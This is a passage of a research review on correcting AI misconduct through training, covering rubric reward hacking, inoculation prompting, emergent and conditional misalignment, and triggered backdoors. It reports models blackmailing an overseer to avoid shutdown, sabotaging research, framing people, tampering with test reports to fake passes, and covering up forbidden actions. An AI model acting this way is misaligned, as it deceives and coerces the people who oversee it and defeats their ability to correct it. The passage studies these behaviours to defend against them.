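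Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs differed only in the judge, so they don't show whether rubrics work better than a single overall mark. But the researchers also offer a way to detect when training has stopped helping. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the model is to produce the same answers without it. This is nearly the same comparison as hint reliance. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time real improvement stopped. The training judge's own scores didn't show that improvement had stopped.

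*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the judge's role more directly by planting known biases in the judge and observing when models begin to exploit them.

Another approach is to make the rubric less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. They scored all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. They trained models with a weaker judge and had a stronger one grade them on unfamiliar tests every 20 steps. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion weights.

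| Test and training | Best score during training | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria removed | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With the full medical rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science model still lost 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 with the full rubric.

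Stopping training in time would have made a larger difference. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the later average of the model trained with half the criteria removed. Finding that peak required the stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. It is too expensive for scoring every attempt but affordable for occasional checks.

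## Training experiments that correct a model's conduct

An overseer who wants a model not to lie, cheat or threaten people can't list every situation in which it might, the way a rubric can list the facts that a medical answer should contain. Often no program can check whether the model behaved well, either. The overseer has to train the model on some situations and hope that the correction carries over to others.

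### Good conduct in familiar dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct one such fault in its Claude models. In one fictional test, a model working as an office assistant learns from emails that the company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless that person cancelled the shutdown. Two other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across the three tests.

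The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on situations like the tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of dilemmas in which the assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples with Anthropic's preference model, which scores responses during ordinary training, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that this scorer, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of such situations, which suggests that an overseer that shares a model's fault can't correct it just by scoring its responses.

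The researchers then had the model write the responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training. The new responses more often explained the ethical reasons for refusing, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
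|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

This is good evidence that a demonstration works better when it includes reasons. However, the instruction also asked for openness and deference, which may have changed what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself.

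The last row of the table comes from a different kind of training, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist at an electricity company asks how much of the grid an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The model faces no threat in this example and has no chance to do anything wrong.

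In the last step of preparing the training conversations about ethics, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. A model trained on the conversations without this step still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

### Audits outside the training situations

A low misconduct score on tests that closely resemble the training data could mean only that the model has learned to recognise this kind of test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used an automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct on the audit's measures. The model trained on advice did best overall.

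The audited models seem to have included the one trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas with ethical reasoning. If so, including reasons in the training examples isn't enough to make a correction carry over to other situations when all the examples come from one kind of situation.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it illustrates why Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training risky. An overseer who trains on the test can no longer use it to tell whether the model behaves well elsewhere.

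### Documents and stories about good conduct

Anthropic also tried to teach good conduct without example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. They trained a model on this text before teaching it to hold conversations. The largest sets of documents, which emphasised stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

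The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. They included the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, so the model could learn why the characters acted as they did. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers also wrote many of the stories to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they don't know whether this mattered, since any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked as well.

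The advice data led to a lower rate of misconduct with far less text, but this doesn't show that it is the better method, because the researchers used different starting models and reported different tests. They also found that the methods' benefits were cumulative. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related project that Anthropic published in the same month, found that first teaching a model the content of its specification improves how it generalises from later training.

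Seven months later, Anthropic's researchers were less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

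These statements are consistent with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but even the best kind could fail in many situations. The incidents do weaken the evidence from audits, since a model can do well on an audit that misses the situations in which it behaves badly.

### Reward hacking that spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tests began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the models learned about the cheats either from their prompts or from artificial documents, then practised programming tasks on which the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program before the tests could run, and another changed the test report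 to show a pass.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to correct the damage with ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that this removed the misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, so an overseer who looked only at conversations would have thought the correction had worked.

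Kutasov and colleagues give a similar explanation for Claude 4's blackmail. Nearly all of the model's training in harmless behaviour had used conversations without tools, and its effects carried over poorly to agentic tasks. When the researchers later added tool descriptions to some of these training prompts, misconduct fell slightly faster during training, even though the model never needed to use the tools.

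In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated MacDiarmid's experiment with four publicly available models. The models learned to cheat in most of the training runs, but the effect on their other behaviour varied between tests and between runs. After one run, a 7B model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of attempts at one test, but misbehaved on only 2.5 per cent of a set of general questions. After a second run with the same settings, it framed the colleague in 39 per cent of attempts. The model also misbehaved slightly more after similar training without the cheats, so the cheating may not explain all of the increase. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways to do so, without becoming more broadly misaligned.

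The UK researchers suggest that their models may have memorised three simple cheats instead of developing a general habit of cheating. Publicly available models may also associate cheating less strongly with bad character than Claude does. Reward hacking can spread to other misconduct but doesn't always, and researchers can't yet predict when it will.

### Asking for the misconduct

Suppose developers have thousands of solutions for training a coding model, but many of them hard-code the expected outputs. If finding and replacing these solutions is impractical, the developers can use a method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the prompts that asks for hard-coding, train the model on the faulty solutions, and then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

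In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 7B model and solutions that were all hard-coded. One instruction asked for code that would pass the test shown in the prompt but break on anything else. After training, the model hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, it solved more problems than it had before training. It had probably learned from the faulty solutions to follow instructions and write valid Python.

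Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the C# programming language, worked much worse, so the content of the prompt mattered. The researchers also trained a model on the hard-coded solutions without any added instruction, then told it to write a general solution when they tested it. This helped less than any of the four inoculation prompts and did not undo the hard-coding the model had already learned.

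Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use a harmless example to illustrate how the method may work. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. If the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. If the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes one feature of the answers less surprising, so the model's general behaviour needs to change less to account for it.

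They also trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which earlier research had found could lead to misconduct on unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced that misconduct, which then appeared mostly when the instruction was present. But the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, which had described a bad character and not bad code.

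An overseer needs to know the fault to use this method, and small changes in the instruction's wording can matter. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which it always praised the user's correct answers to mathematics problems, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this effect, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, but not reliably.

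Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the spread of misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent in MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results when they trained a 7B model once with each of six prompts. On the two tests that showed the most misconduct, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates. With only one run per prompt, this is weak evidence that the method may not work equally well for every model.

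### Conduct tied to a prompt

Inoculation may work by tying misconduct to the training prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by putting reminders of the training data into later prompts.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with many ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same format as those answers. The researchers inoculated other copies by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of these copies almost never gave the name without the instruction, but gave it nearly every time with it. Some also gave it when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". An overseer who adds a rule against a behaviour may therefore trigger it if the rule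 resembles the training prompt closely enough.

A different inoculation prompt had this effect only when a later prompt was very similar to it. Tan and colleagues could also bring back misconduct in their inoculated models, for example by telling a model that it writes insecure code.

Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide misconduct in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave bad answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the usual test, but the rate was 25 per cent when the prompt asked it to put its answer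 in Python code.

Good conduct can depend on the prompt too. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a fictional test scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The effect of its safety training seems to depend partly on the name. A correction can also depend on the instruction that produced it, so that a model writes general code only while its prompt tells it to.

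Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by generating good responses with an instruction, then removing the instruction before training. Song and colleagues similarly removed critiques from the prompt before training on the revisions. Azarbal and colleagues, whose work Dubiński and colleagues describe, generated good responses with prompts that discouraged misconduct, then trained the model as if it had written them under prompts that allowed misconduct. This taught the model to behave well even when its instructions allowed it not to.

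Together, these experiments suggest that an overseer should keep the instruction in the training prompt when the example is bad and remove it when the example is good. This isn't a strict rule, because training with hints in the prompt improved models' later performance in mathematics without hints.

Giving reasons seems to limit how far a model generalises from bad examples, as well as increase the effect of good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that presented them as a game. When the training examples included the reasoning behind each wrong answer, 3.1 per cent of the model's later answers to unrelated questions were bad, even with the inoculation prompt present. Without the reasoning, the rate was 6.3 per cent. The model may have generalised less because a wrong answer given as part of a game is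 weaker evidence of a dishonest character than the same answer without an explanation.

### Further training

Developers rarely stop training after they correct a fault, and teaching the model programming or the use of new tools could undo the correction.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their corrections survived reinforcement learning, using four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning, meaning further training on example conversations. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of these were then fine-tuned on good conduct or on questions about the model's values. The researchers then trained all four in environments meant to encourage harmless behaviour. The models with the extra training kept their advantage, and their conduct continued to improve.

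This result is promising, but the test was easy because the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the correction. A harder test would reward the model for misconduct after the correction. For the coding model, that would mean correcting its hard-coding, then training it on tasks with weak tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in such conditions. They say developers also have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

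Dubiński and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which developers try to correct misconduct with later training. They first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave bad answers in the usual test. When the prompt was about code, it gave them 0.41 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often. The later training removed nearly all of the misconduct, but what remained would be easy to miss.

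If 10,000 ordinary conversations can remove most of a bad habit, unrelated training might also wear away a good one. But good conduct and misconduct may not be equally easy to remove. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger. This behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

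Even if misconduct disappears during training, the correction may not last. In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, the model learned to cheat, lost almost all its reward, and then learned to cheat again more reliably. The researchers don't know why. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation becomes less effective over longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stops treating the added instruction as an instruction.

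### Correcting the hard-coding model

An overseer who wants the coding model to stop hard-coding could train it with a verdict, a rule, a reason or a demonstration.

| Help | What the training would contain | Closest evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A score of zero for each hard-coded solution | Choosing examples with a poor judge of conduct worked badly |
| Rule | A prompt that says code must work on unseen inputs | Models told not to cheat still learned to do so when cheating earned a reward |
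| Reason | An explanation of why hard-coding defeats the purpose of the tests | Ethical reasoning in the responses cut misconduct from 15 to 3 per cent |
| Demonstration | General solutions without comment | Good conduct without added reasoning cut misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent |

The evidence against relying on a rule is the most direct, because it comes from programming tasks. Golechha and colleagues described the cheats in the prompt and told the models not to use them, but the tests still rewarded cheating, and most models learned to cheat. In the comparison of six prompts, telling the 7B model not to cheat only delayed the cheating. The rule might work better with a score that enforced it, but then the overseer would need to detect hard-coding reliably, and most of the improvement might come from the score rather than the rule.

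The evidence for teaching a model reasons comes from blackmail and similar dilemmas, so it may not apply to programming. An overseer could adapt the advice method by training the model on conversations with programmers who are tempted to meet a deadline by hard-coding the outputs their tests expect. The model would explain that the tests are meant to show whether the code works for other inputs, and suggest telling the manager that the work is unfinished. That explanation might also discourage the model from inventing results when analysing data. A set of correct functions gives it much less information about how to handle that case.

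Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that combining reasons and demonstrations works best. This makes sense for the coding model, which could learn to give excellent advice about honest programming and still be unable to find the second-largest number in a list.

None of these experiments compares all four kinds of help on the same fault. Kutasov and colleagues come closest by comparing demonstrations with and without ethical reasoning, but they have no matching version with only a rule or only a score. A fair comparison would start with identical copies of a model that hard-codes and give each copy a different kind of help, with the same number of examples. It would then remove the help and test the copies on new programming problems and on data analysis, both before and after further training with weak tests.
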